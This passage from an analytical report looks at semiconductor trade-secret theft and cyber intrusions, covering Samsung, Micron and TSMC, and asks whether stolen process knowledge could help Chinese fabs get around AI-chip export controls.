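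The two companies also differed in their staff. Jinhua relied on UMC, whose engineers were experienced in making logic chips but, except for the few from Micron, had never manufactured DRAM. When UMC withdrew, most of Jinhua's expertise returned to Taiwan. CXMT employed its Korean engineers directly, including some who had run the process it wanted, and later brought in a second development team. These engineers could recognise when a result looked wrong and had some idea of how Samsung had dealt with it. CXMT's ability to absorb the technology therefore came from the people it hired as well as from stolen documents.

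The timing of discovery also mattered. Taiwanese investigators searched UMC while the DRAM project was still in development, and Micron sued in an American court before Jinhua's plant was finished. The Samsung photographs came to light only in 2022, when a prosecution could punish the people involved but could not remove the knowledge from a working factory. That was six years after the alleged theft and about a year before CXMT reached mass production at 18 nanometres.

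The two companies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed to their different outcomes. The ban alone would have stopped Jinhua, however good its staff and recipes. Jinhua's case supports the conclusion that stolen process knowledge is useless without machines, while CXMT's supports only the weaker claim that such knowledge can help a company that already has machines, money and experienced people. Such a company might have succeeded without it, but later.

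### The photographs of TSMC's 2-nanometre process

The best-known theft from TSMC involved Tokyo Electron, a supplier in a friendly country. Chen Li-ming had worked on yield at one of TSMC's plants in Hsinchu before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From the middle of 2023 he met former colleagues in restaurants and private homes. ifeng's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026) reports that they logged in to TSMC's systems remotely and he photographed more than ten confidential documents on their screens with a phone. One of the engineers reportedly used a co-worker's login. A company can block downloads and record which files an employee copies, but when someone photographs a screen, its network records only an ordinary login.

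Prosecutors say Chen Li-ming wanted to help Tokyo Electron sell etching machines for TSMC's 2-nanometre node. When a foundry develops a new node, it tests rival machines for each production step and chooses one for mass production. The chosen supplier can expect to sell the same model for every production line at that node. Suppliers normally know only what the customer tells them about competing machines. Tokyo Electron's engineers could have used TSMC's internal data to learn where their machine fell short and what results they had to match.

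Of the alleged recipients in these cases, Tokyo Electron was the best able to use what it got. It already built etching machines and had staff who understood them, and it needed to improve one product rather than assemble an entire process. But the main convictions were for obtaining secrets with the intention of using them outside Taiwan, which does not require proof of use. It is not publicly known whether the data improved a machine or won the company an order.

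In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison. Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, two TSMC engineers who had supplied him with data, received three and two years respectively and did not appeal. A third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, received six years. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on 30 July, making their sentences final (Hsieh, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*).

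Investigators discovered Chen Wei-chieh's role after finding more of TSMC's secrets on a Tokyo Electron hard drive. Another Tokyo Electron employee, Lu Yi-yin, had deleted images of TSMC's documents from the company's systems. When the deleted files reappeared, for reasons nobody has explained, she told her employer, which informed the authorities. The court gave her a ten-month suspended sentence, and her appeal was pending at the end of July.

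### Tokyo Electron's penalty and its position

Prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, arguing that it had a duty to supervise Chen Li-ming. The court suspended the subsidiary's sentence for three years on condition that it pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the Taiwanese treasury, about $4.6 million in all. That sum is trivial for Tokyo Electron, one of the world's largest equipment makers, but the damage to its relationship with TSMC, which decides whose machines go into the most advanced fabs, could cost it far more.

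Tokyo Electron said in August 2025 that it had dismissed the employee, was cooperating with the authorities and had found no evidence that the information had reached a third party. TSMC's data was later found on a company hard drive, not just on one man's phone, but this does not contradict the statement, since the files may have stayed inside the firm. The company was convicted of failing to supervise, not of ordering the theft, and did not appeal.

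### Taiwan's law on core technologies

The case produced the first verdict under provisions that Taiwan added to its National Security Act in 2022. The provisions protect trade secrets in "national core key technologies". The government's published list of these technologies includes methods for making chips at 14 nanometres and below, and the gases, chemicals and equipment technology those methods depend on. Anyone who obtains such a secret for a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, or for an organisation they control, faces five to twelve years in prison. Obtaining one to use outside Taiwan carries three to ten years. Courts can also fine a company whose employee commits such an offence, unless the company did its best to prevent it.

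The second offence is not tied to any particular foreign state, so the court could apply it to a Japanese supplier. The government published its first list in December 2023, several months after Chen Li-ming began approaching his former colleagues. That may be why the court convicted him partly under the ordinary trade secrets law, which has lower penalties.

Like an export control, the National Security Act treats a secret as something that can harm national security when it leaves the country. But a licensing system requires a company to get permission before it sends a recipe abroad, while the Act punishes an employee afterwards, so it has to work mainly through deterrence. A ten-year sentence may deter an engineer who wants to stay in Taiwan, but it is less likely to deter someone like Park, who left for China and did not come back.

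### The 21 documents allegedly meant for China

On 20 July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors brought the first case under these provisions that involves China. They charged a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, with copying 21 documents about core technologies in 2023 and 2024. According to *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026), which draws on agency reports, they allege that he conspired with a man from Hong Kong to set up CSMAC, a company in China that would analyse semiconductor materials. They did not charge the man from Hong Kong because he has died. Prosecutors want a seven-year sentence for the deputy manager, who was in custody and could not be reached by Reuters for comment.

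Most reports describe one defendant, but Chen (2026) writes in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* that prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees. James (2026) reports in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* that the investigation grew out of an inquiry into an alleged espionage network linked to the Chinese military. Herald Economy (2026) reports in *TSMC 기밀 중국에 넘기려다 덜미…대만 검찰, 前직원 징역 7년 구형* that there was also a plan to recruit chip specialists.

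A materials analysis company could plausibly pass on this kind of knowledge. Such firms examine failed chips for fabs and tell them what went wrong. An analyst who knew what a properly made layer looks like at TSMC could give a Chinese fab better advice without showing it a TSMC document. The company could also serve several fabs, so one set of files might help more than one chipmaker.

TSMC discovered the copying through an internal investigation and reportedly recovered all the copied documents. If it acted before anyone in China saw them, this was only an attempted transfer. But recovering documents gives less assurance than recovering a stolen machine, because TSMC cannot account for copies it doesn't know about, such as photographs, or for what the deputy manager remembers. Prosecutors accuse him of planning to use the documents in China but have not alleged that a Chinese fab received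 them.

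## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the known thefts and attempts. Dwell time applies only to intrusions. The delay runs from the first known entry or theft to the first public account, unless a cell gives another starting point.

| Victim and kind of firm | Method | Dwell time | Data taken | Alleged culprit and strength of the evidence | Delay before the public knew | Known use |
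|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese firm, Case A (kind not public) | Intrusion, employee's VPN login | 2 days | Account names, scrambled passwords | Chimera; CyCraft suspected a Chinese group | Months; firm never named | None |
| Taiwanese firm, Case B (probably a chip designer) | Intrusion, route uncertain | Over a year | Apparently chip documents, SDKs, source code | As in Case A | Over a year; firm never named | None |
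| NXP (chip designer with fabs) | Intrusion, leaked passwords | Over 2 years | Intellectual property, mailboxes; no inventory | Chimera; moderate confidence that it served Chinese interests | Over 2 years for a brief notice, 6 for details | None |
| ASML, 2015 (equipment maker) | Intrusion, route not public | Short, according to ASML | Little, according to ASML's early findings | Chinese state, according to anonymous insiders | Not public | None |
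| Nvidia, 2022 (chip designer) | Intrusion, route not public | Not public | Source code, passwords, two signing keys | Lapsus$; a jury found that two teenagers took part | Days after discovery | Criminals signed malware |
| Two South Korean equipment makers | Intrusion, vulnerable servers | Not public | Design drawings, photographs of facilities | North Korea, according to South Korean intelligence | 1 to 3 months | None |
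| Taiwanese chip firms, 2025 | Phishing | No confirmed entry | Nothing confirmed | China-aligned groups, according to Proofpoint | Months | None |
| Advantest (equipment maker) | Ransomware | Not public | Personal information | Not public | 8 months for the data loss | None |
| Analog Devices (chip designer with fabs) | Intrusion, route not public | Not public | Files, contents not public | Not public | 6 weeks at most after discovery | None |
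| TSMC staff records, 2026 (foundry) | Apparently through a cloud provider | Not public | Employee data | Unnamed hacker | Days after the data went on sale | None |
| Nvidia, 2026 (chip designer) | Extortion claim, perhaps involving a supplier | Unconfirmed | 650 gigabytes claimed | INC Ransom, by its own claim | Unknown | None |
| ASML's software subsidiary | Insiders, USB sticks | – | Software files | Rival firm; civil judgment | Up to 4 years | Alleged, in competing software |
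| ASML in China | Insider, method not public | – | Data on proprietary technology | Former employee, according to ASML | Not public | None |
| ASML and other employers of German A. | Insider, Google Drive and Telegram | – | Information on setting up production lines | Engineer convicted | About 2 years | None |
| Micron (memory maker) | Insiders, files carried to UMC | – | DRAM design rules and other files | UMC pleaded guilty; Jinhua acquitted | Up to 2 years | UMC adjusted its design rules |
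| Samsung (memory maker) | Insiders, notes and photographs | – | Steps of the 18-nanometre DRAM process | Individuals convicted; other trials continue | About 7 years | CXMT's production, according to prosecutors |
| TSMC, 2-nanometre process (foundry) | Insiders, photographs of screens | – | Process documents | Former employee and engineers convicted | About 2 years | None |
| TSMC, 21 documents (foundry) | Insider, copying | – | Documents on core technologies | Former deputy manager charged | 2 to 3 years | None |

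The table omits the 2018 virus at TSMC and the attack on MKS, which mattered because of lost production. It also omits China's EUV prototype, because nobody has established how much of the engineers' knowledge was stolen.

### What outsiders and insiders took

Five of the seven known insider thefts involved process knowledge, meaning information about how to manufacture chips. Outside intruders took source code, drawings, chip documents, passwords and staff records, but none of them is confirmed to have taken process knowledge.

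But few of the intruders broke into companies where they could have found much of it. Nvidia has no fab, the Case B victim probably designed chips, and the South Korean firms made equipment. A fair test needs a break-in at a company that runs fabs. NXP and Analog Devices are the clearest examples, but neither has disclosed what was in the stolen files. Insider thefts are also better documented because prosecutors have to tell the court which secrets an employee took. Foreign hackers rarely stand trial, so their victims can stay vague about what was stolen.

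In the 2-nanometre case, TSMC's engineers opened process documents through a remote login, which suggests that outsiders could reach such documents too. An intruder who obtained such a login and got past any further checks might have seen the same screens, but would have had no engineer to pick out the important documents and explain them.

The use of stolen material is beyond serious dispute in only two cases: UMC used it to adjust its design rules, and criminals signed malware with Nvidia's old keys. A security company can see data leaving a network but can seldom see where it goes. The evidence about UMC came from a search of its offices and a guilty plea. Investigators are unlikely to get such evidence from a state-owned company in China.

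### How intruders got in and how long they stayed

In Case A and at NXP, investigators documented that intruders got in with employees' real passwords. In South Korea, the hackers got in through weaknesses in servers. How intruders entered the other victims' networks is uncertain or unpublished, so the table does not show that most intruders log in as staff. There is better evidence that they behave like staff once inside, since both Chimera and the North Korean hackers relied on accounts or tools the victims already had.

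Only three intrusions have a reasonably well-established dwell time. One lasted two days, at a company that was paying for monitoring, and luck helped end the other two. These figures exclude undetected intrusions, so the true times may well be longer.

The attacker's motive largely determines when the public learns of a breach. Lapsus$ announced its theft within days because it wanted attention, while the details of the NXP breach took six years to emerge. Extortion is therefore overrepresented relative to spying in the public cases, and recent years appear to have had fewer breaches than they did.

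If N intrusions take place, victims detect a fraction d of them, and a fraction p of those become public, the number that outsiders can count is

V = N × d × p

If d were one half and p were one fifth, outsiders would see 10 out of 100 intrusions. These values are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for chip firms.

### Who benefits from each account

Firms have an interest in calling a theft immaterial, as NXP and ASML did. Security vendors have the opposite interest, because a frightening report brings in customers.

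Prosecutors benefit from large financial estimates. In 2018 the US Justice Department valued the Micron secrets at up to $8.75 billion, but UMC reached a plea bargain, so no court had to test the figure. South Korean prosecutors' estimate of Samsung's lost sales for 2024 exceeds CXMT's entire revenue that year. Victims' early estimates can also keep circulating after they are corrected, as TSMC's first figure for its 2018 virus apparently did.

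Companies tend to understate how much was lost, security vendors to overstate how much hacking is going on, and prosecutors to overstate what a secret was worth. These errors do not cancel out, because they concern different things.

### What American disclosure rules force out

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) adopted a rule requiring companies whose shares trade in the United States to disclose material cyber incidents. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* explains that a company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, not of finding the intruder. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". An unfinished investigation does not justify a late filing, according to JD Supra. The Attorney General can postpone a filing by up to 30 days if disclosure would endanger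 national security or public safety, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Disclosure Rules for Cybersecurity Incidents and Governance and Key Takeaways*.

The filing has to cover the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. It doesn't have to list the stolen files or name a culprit. The SEC's guidance mentions the theft of a company's "crown jewels", which should include a chipmaker's process recipes. But the company judges what is material to its investors.

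The rule took effect in December 2023, too late for NXP. It would probably not have produced a fuller account anyway, since NXP maintained that the damage was immaterial.

Foreign companies that report to the SEC, such as TSMC and ASML, have a looser duty to disclose. They use Form 6-K mainly to pass on what they have already published, or had to publish, elsewhere, though the *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from the American financial industry association SIFMA and its allies, describes their disclosures on the form as similar to those of domestic companies. Advantest and Tokyo Electron, which are not listed on an American stock exchange, do not have to file at all.

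The only available count of filings is a rough one from a compliance website, compliancehub.wiki. By that count, 54 companies made 80 filings about cyber incidents between December 2023 and early 2025. Only 26 of those filings used the heading for material incidents. Companies can use another heading to report an incident without calling it material.

Trade associations want the SEC to abolish even this requirement, or limit it to incidents that cause "actual harm" and material disruption, according to LexBlog. The narrower version could exempt much of the espionage in the table, because copying files does not disrupt operations.

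### What CrowdStrike counted

Security companies' statistics cover more victims than the public cases do, but they rarely report chip firms separately. In June 2026 the American company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that groups linked to China carried out more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026. "Technology" covers hardware, software and IT services as well as semiconductors, and CrowdStrike did not identify the targeted companies, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026).

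TechInformed reports the exact shares as 58.5 per cent for China, 22 for North Korea, 14.6 for Iran and 4.9 for Russia. The smallest total that gives all four percentages is 41 intrusions, divided 24, 9, 6 and 2. CrowdStrike may have counted more, but the widely quoted statistic could rest on a few dozen cases.

The breakdown also leaves out the busiest state-backed group, Famous Chollima, made up of North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities, mainly to earn money for the regime. CrowdStrike excluded the group because its volume would have distorted the rest. It separately attributed 47 per cent of state-sponsored intrusions in which a person was operating the victim's machines to the group. If both figures count the same kind of event, China's share falls to about 31 per cent when the group is included (0.585 × 0.53).

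Criminals carried out 65 per cent of these hands-on intrusions against technology companies. Extortionists named 572 technology organisations on their websites, and sellers advertised access to 277, nearly 30 per cent more than before. Both counts rely on the criminals' own claims, and entries such as The Gentlemen's listing of Nvidia, for which the group showed no files, can inflate them.

CrowdStrike's press release makes stronger claims than the company's blog post. The release's headline says China is stealing AI capabilities that it "can't build", while the blog post says only that AI is "likely" a high-value target. The release also describes 340 American entities as "impacted" by a group called Murky Panda, while the blog post refers to attacks against more than 340 mostly American organisations in several sectors. The attackers used password spraying, which means trying a few common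 passwords on many accounts, so an organisation can be attacked without being breached. Another Chinese group, Warp Panda, exploited software flaws instead, so these examples also do not show that attackers usually get in with valid logins.

### China's denials

Beijing denies all involvement in overseas cyber espionage (Chen, Lee and colleagues, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*). In August 2026, American authorities seized web domains that they linked to Chinese state hackers. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that the accusation "lacks evidence" and called the United States a "hacking empire" (Feng (2026), *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*). He had a point about evidence, since governments and vendors often withhold some of theirs. But because Beijing denies every case, its denials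 don't help outsiders judge any particular one.

The New York Times reported in November 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security had set up a working group on chips under its own chief. The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) summarises the report, which cites current and former officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. The group's tasks reportedly include helping companies smuggle chips and gathering intelligence on the industry. The campaign had run for at least two years, which makes state direction of recent espionage more plausible. The report does not show who directed Chimera, whose known intrusions ended in 2020.

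Some alleged spying does not fit the table. American intelligence officials reportedly believed that Alice Huang, an executive linked to Megaspeed, had been passing information to Beijing. Press reports identify her as a romantic partner of Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports about his affairs (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline of the events, quotes China calling the spying claims "entirely baseless vilification and smearing". The public allegations concern information and the diversion of chips, not stolen designs.

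### American spying on Chinese companies

The best-documented Western operation against a Chinese company that designs chips became public in March 2014. Citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the US National Security Agency had entered Huawei's headquarters network and copied emails and source code. The agency wanted to learn whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military and to exploit the network equipment Huawei sold abroad. Huawei already had a chip-design subsidiary, but the reports did not describe any theft of chip designs.

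In December 2024 China's national cyber incident centre, CNCERT, accused a suspected American intelligence agency of hacking two Chinese technology organisations for trade secrets (CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber center points finger at U.S. over alleged cyberattacks*). CNCERT later said that in one case the intruders exploited a flaw in document-security software, then used the victim's update server to infect more than 270 computers. It described the victims as a materials design institute and an energy and information technology company, so neither was a chipmaker.

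In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke unusually openly about such spying. According to a Global Times opinion piece carried by China Military as *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), he said that information held by Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology could count as intelligence for the CIA. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reports more cautiously that Ellis implied American agencies were spying on Beijing. China's commerce ministry condemned the "bandit logic of hegemony" in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026).

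The ministry also accused Washington of breaking its own rules. Its full statement, published by ifeng, cites a 2014 presidential directive and a 2022 executive order that forbid American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. These rules restrict the purpose of spying, not the choice of target. The CIA could steal a Chinese fab's yield figures to help officials set export controls, but not to help Intel compete. Outsiders can hardly check whether the agency follows this restriction.

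No Western intrusion at a Chinese fab is publicly documented. A Chinese chipmaker that found one would have good reason to keep it secret, since disclosing it would reveal the company's weaknesses and might expose what the intruders had learned. That is at least part of the reason the table lists no Chinese victims.

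## Whether stolen process knowledge can defeat export controls

Export controls on AI chips assume that China cannot soon make comparable accelerators in comparable numbers. Thieves have already taken process knowledge from Micron, Samsung and TSMC, so the assumption needs testing. To defeat the controls, theft would have to help Chinese fabs make enough good accelerators that Chinese AI developers no longer needed foreign ones. Theft that achieved much less could still weaken the controls, for instance by bringing a Chinese process into production two years early.

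### The argument in premises

The case for thinking that theft can defeat the controls runs as follows:

1. Someone can steal the process knowledge for making advanced AI chips.
2. What they steal is complete enough to use.
3. The fab that receives it can absorb it, meaning turn it into working production.
4. That fab has the machines the process calls for, or can replace them.
5. The chips arrive before the technology has moved on.
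6. Therefore theft can supply the chips that the controls withhold.

The five premises have to be true of the same process, and that condition is harder to meet than it looks. TSMC's 2-nanometre process is worth stealing, and a thief has photographed parts of it, but it needs EUV scanners that ASML has never sold to a Chinese customer. Chinese fabs have machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, but TSMC has been making those since 2018, so that process is less worth stealing.

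### Taking enough of a process

UMC's guilty plea and the convictions in South Korea and Taiwan leave little doubt that people can steal process knowledge. However, no investigator has publicly shown that a thief held a leading node's entire process. Chen Li-ming photographed more than ten TSMC documents, and a process with a thousand steps fills many more. But an employee who took more may have gone undetected.

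It is less certain that the stolen knowledge is complete enough. The notebook that allegedly carried Samsung's process to CXMT could hold the order of the steps but few of the settings. A fab with different machines has to rework many of the settings anyway.

However, a thief can combine stolen files with knowledge from other sources. Equipment makers help customers set up their machines, patents and conference papers describe many materials, and anyone can buy a finished chip and measure it under an electron microscope. Former employees can fill in some of the rest. The stolen files need to cover only what the receiving fab still lacks, which is much less for a fab that already makes 14-nanometre chips than for one starting from nothing.

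### What research says about absorption

The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends on what it already knows. They called this ability "absorptive capacity" and thought firms built it partly by doing their own research. If they were right, a company cannot replace its own research with espionage, because it would lose the people who could tell which stolen documents mattered.

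The best estimate of what industrial espionage is worth comes from East Germany. Its foreign intelligence service recorded what its sources sent home in a database called SIRA. According to Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, the database covers 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989, with the date each arrived and the code name of its source. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, compared this flow with the productivity of East and West German industry, sector by sector. They used total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In the usual formula

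Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is the weight given to capital, and A is total factor productivity (TFP). If a spy delivers a better production method, the same workers and machines produce more, so A rises.

Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the stolen information, the ratio of East to West German TFP would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American think tank ITIF (2020), summarising an earlier version of the study, puts West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's. East Germany was therefore at about 28 per cent of the western level, and would have been at about 24 per cent without its spies. ITIF also reports a return of more than 500 to 1 on the money spent on espionage, but East Germany remained very far behind.

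Most of East Germany's gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, so one good process recipe may be worth more than a large volume of stolen email. The gain was also larger in sectors closer to West Germany's technological frontier, which fits the idea that absorbing stolen knowledge depends on existing skill. The earlier version of the paper put the gain in electronics at 41 per cent. China's chip industry is closer to today's frontier than most East German industry was to West Germany's, so the national average probably understates what China could gain. But the estimate would be too high if the spies concentrated on sectors that were improving for other reasons, such as better engineers, because total factor productivity adjusts for extra machines but not for the quality of staff.

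Productivity figures alone don't measure how spying affected East Germany's own research. A director who expects a stolen design next year has less reason to fund experiments this year, and without experiments a country gradually loses the people who could understand what its spies steal. In 1988 East Germany presented a 1-megabit memory chip, but it never mass-produced it. Toshiba had by then been mass-producing chips of that capacity for about two years.

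### Soviet chips and stolen weapon designs

Soviet engineers had both stolen documents and Western chips they could take apart. In the early 1960s Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet electronics, told engineers to copy a Texas Instruments chip exactly. By the end of the 1970s Soviet factories were making a copy of Intel's 8080, a 1974 processor with a few thousand transistors. Engineers can work out the circuit of a chip that simple by photographing it layer by layer. Soviet agents and front companies also obtained hundreds of Western chipmaking machines despite an embargo.

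The Soviet industry never caught up. The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying helped keep it behind, because each copied chip was already outdated when it went into production. Examining a chip under a microscope also reveals little about how pure the chemicals were or how the fab kept its yield up. China differs from the Soviet Union in ways that should help it. Its chipmakers have demanding civilian customers, employ many engineers who trained at foreign firms, and have been able to buy most of their machines and materials openly.

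In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) draw on the history of weapons to make a more general argument against the "advantage of backwardness", the idea that a latecomer can catch up quickly and cheaply by using the leader's research. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but a century later China was struggling to bring its fighter jets up to American standards. Gilli and Gilli attribute this difference to the exponential growth in the complexity of weapons, and conclude that imitation no longer saves time or money.

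A modern weapon can develop many small faults, any one of which may ruin it, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article cites an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean about 29,500 defects in a program of five million lines. Someone who steals the finished program also gets the corrections, but may not know why the programmers made them, and risks reintroducing the faults with every change.

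A chip process is similar, since one bad step out of a thousand can ruin a die. But a fab makes and tests huge numbers of identical dies, so its engineers learn within weeks or months whether a change helped, while an aircraft maker has only a few prototypes and has to fly them. For chips, the claim that imitation saves no time is probably too strong. CXMT allegedly had Samsung's recipe and did reach mass production, though it took years longer than planned.

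### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV

SMIC shows how far a fab can go in replacing a machine it cannot buy. It has no EUV scanners for production, yet by 2022 it was shipping 7-nanometre chips. It prints them with immersion DUV scanners. The finest pitch (the distance from one line to the next) that a scanner can print in a single exposure is

p = 2 × k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures the width of the cone of light that the lens can use, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion scanner has a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nanometres. In practice fabs stop a little short of 80. For a standard EUV scanner, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, the limit is about 20.

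A fab without EUV can multiply the lines after printing them. It prints lines 80 nanometres apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls of film for each, so the pattern repeats every 40 nanometres. This is called double patterning. Repeating the procedure, which is called quadruple patterning, reduces the spacing to 20 nanometres. Further masks cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

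*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in June 2026, examines SMIC's third 7-nanometre process, N+3, using Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. It reports that the fins, the upright slivers of silicon that carry a transistor's current, are about 32 nanometres apart. SMIC would get that spacing by printing lines 128 nanometres apart and doubling their number twice, which is called quadruple patterning. The lowest layer of wiring, with a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, also appears to need quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, are near the limit of double patterning.

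SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre without EUV, compared with about 108 million for TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for some layers. SMIC achieved this density partly through layout, for example by placing electrical contacts directly above the active part of the transistor. The measurements come from a handful of cross-sections, but they are strong evidence that 7-nanometre-class production does not require EUV. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process did not use it either.

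### What SMIC pays in steps and yield

Each extra round of coating and etching adds steps, and each cutting mask has to line up with the patterns already on the wafer. Suppose the extra patterning adds 100 steps. These would reduce output by about 1 per cent if 99.99 per cent of the dies survive each step, and by almost 10 per cent if 99.9 per cent do. SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

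The extra exposures also take up scanner time, which Chinese fabs cannot easily increase. If a wafer needs 60 exposures instead of the 40 an EUV process would need (both numbers are invented), the same number of equally fast scanners can process a third fewer wafers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, lists larger dies, lower yields and longer production times among the drawbacks, and reports that experts consider further advances unlikely to be economically viable. A government that wants AI chips badly enough can subsidize unprofitable production, but the subsidy does not reduce the number of exposures each wafer needs.

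Chips made on N+3 are also inefficient, despite the process's density. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer arithmetic than the Kirin 9030's fastest core and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5, which is more than five times as much work per watt. Apple's better designs and newer TSMC processes both contribute to the difference, so SMIC is responsible for only part of it. AI operators using inefficient chips pay more for electricity and have to remove more heat from every rack.

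By late 2026 SMIC could match a process that TSMC introduced in 2020. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, TechInsights judges N+3 significantly less advanced than the 5-nanometre nodes of TSMC and Samsung. STEEL Team and colleagues think a future N+4 could reach the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, but would take longer, cost more and leave less room for error than the step before it.

Huawei's alternative is to stack circuits. Its executive Richard Yu acknowledged in October that China still relies on DUV machines, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Huawei's LogicFolding method splits one block of logic across several dies and bonds them face to face, which shortens the wires. Huawei aims for the equivalent of 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, counting all the layers. AMD's MI450X reaches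 about 460 million in 2026 by the same count, according to the teardown.

### Where SMIC's knowledge came from

Foreign machines are the clearest part of the explanation for SMIC's 7-nanometre chip. SMIC depends on ASML's scanners, and it bought most of its other advanced equipment from American and Japanese firms before the controls tightened. It could not have made the chip without those machines, whatever process knowledge it had.

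Hiring also mattered a great deal. Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who later helped Samsung develop its 14-nanometre process, became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. SMIC began mass production at 14 nanometres two years later. A Taiwanese court had found that Liang leaked TSMC secrets to Samsung, so hiring and theft are hard to separate in his case, though no comparable ruling covers what he brought to SMIC.

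SMIC has a documented history of taking TSMC's secrets at older nodes. TSMC sued it in 2003 and settled for $175 million in 2005. After a second suit, a California jury found against SMIC in 2009, and SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC shares. These cases concerned processes several generations before 7 nanometres, though engineers who learned from those processes may have used that experience in later work.

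There is little public evidence of theft at 7 nanometres. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that SMIC's N+2 process is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7. The dimensions in the SemiAnalysis teardown do not fit an exact copy, because they imply a spacing of 63 nanometres between transistor gates on N+2, compared with 57 on TSMC's N6, a later version of N7. SMIC also arranges the wiring above the gates differently. A fab could still have borrowed TSMC's materials or order of steps, which dimensions would not reveal.

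SMIC's own research probably explains a growing share of its progress. TSMC turned to EUV after its first 7-nanometre process, so its files are becoming less useful to a fab trying to reach 5 nanometres with DUV. Intel's 10-nanometre process is a closer model for what SMIC is now attempting, and Intel has published a lot about it. Stolen knowledge may have saved SMIC time, especially in its early years, but machines, recruits and experiments are enough to explain N+3.

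According to the teardown, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, on the government's instructions. Unlike a thief, Hua Hong can get the full recipes and ask SMIC's engineers for help. If the transfer succeeds, American sanctions aimed only at SMIC will accomplish less.

### Whether the chips come too late

SMIC's N+3 reached the market in late 2025, about five years after TSMC's N6. CXMT was about five years behind its own plan for 18-nanometre production. If stolen knowledge takes that long to put to use, the leading firms will have moved to newer processes by then.

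An old process can still be worth having. The H200 is made with a process from a family that TSMC first used commercially in 2020, yet in 2026 Nvidia and AMD applied to sell millions of chips of that class to companies with Chinese ties. A Chinese fab that could make H200-class chips in large numbers would relieve much of China's shortage, even if American companies were using better ones.

SMIC is not far from being able to print such a chip, judging by density. The H200's processor covers about 814 square millimetres. If the same design shrank or grew in proportion to the teardown's density figures, on N+3 it would cover

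814 × 137.8 / 113.4 ≈ 990 square millimetres

which is more than the 858 or so that a scanner can print in one exposure. Splitting it into two dies would solve that problem, and Huawei already combines dies in its accelerators. The difficulty lies in the quantity. Two weaker chips can often do the work of one strong one, but only if the fab has enough scanners, the yield is tolerable and someone can supply the HBM. Lateness alone is therefore a poor reason to dismiss theft. The shortage of machines and memory is a better one.

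### Stolen chip designs without a fab

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole one of the largest known collections of AI hardware secrets but produced nothing with them. Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and pays other companies to manufacture them. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

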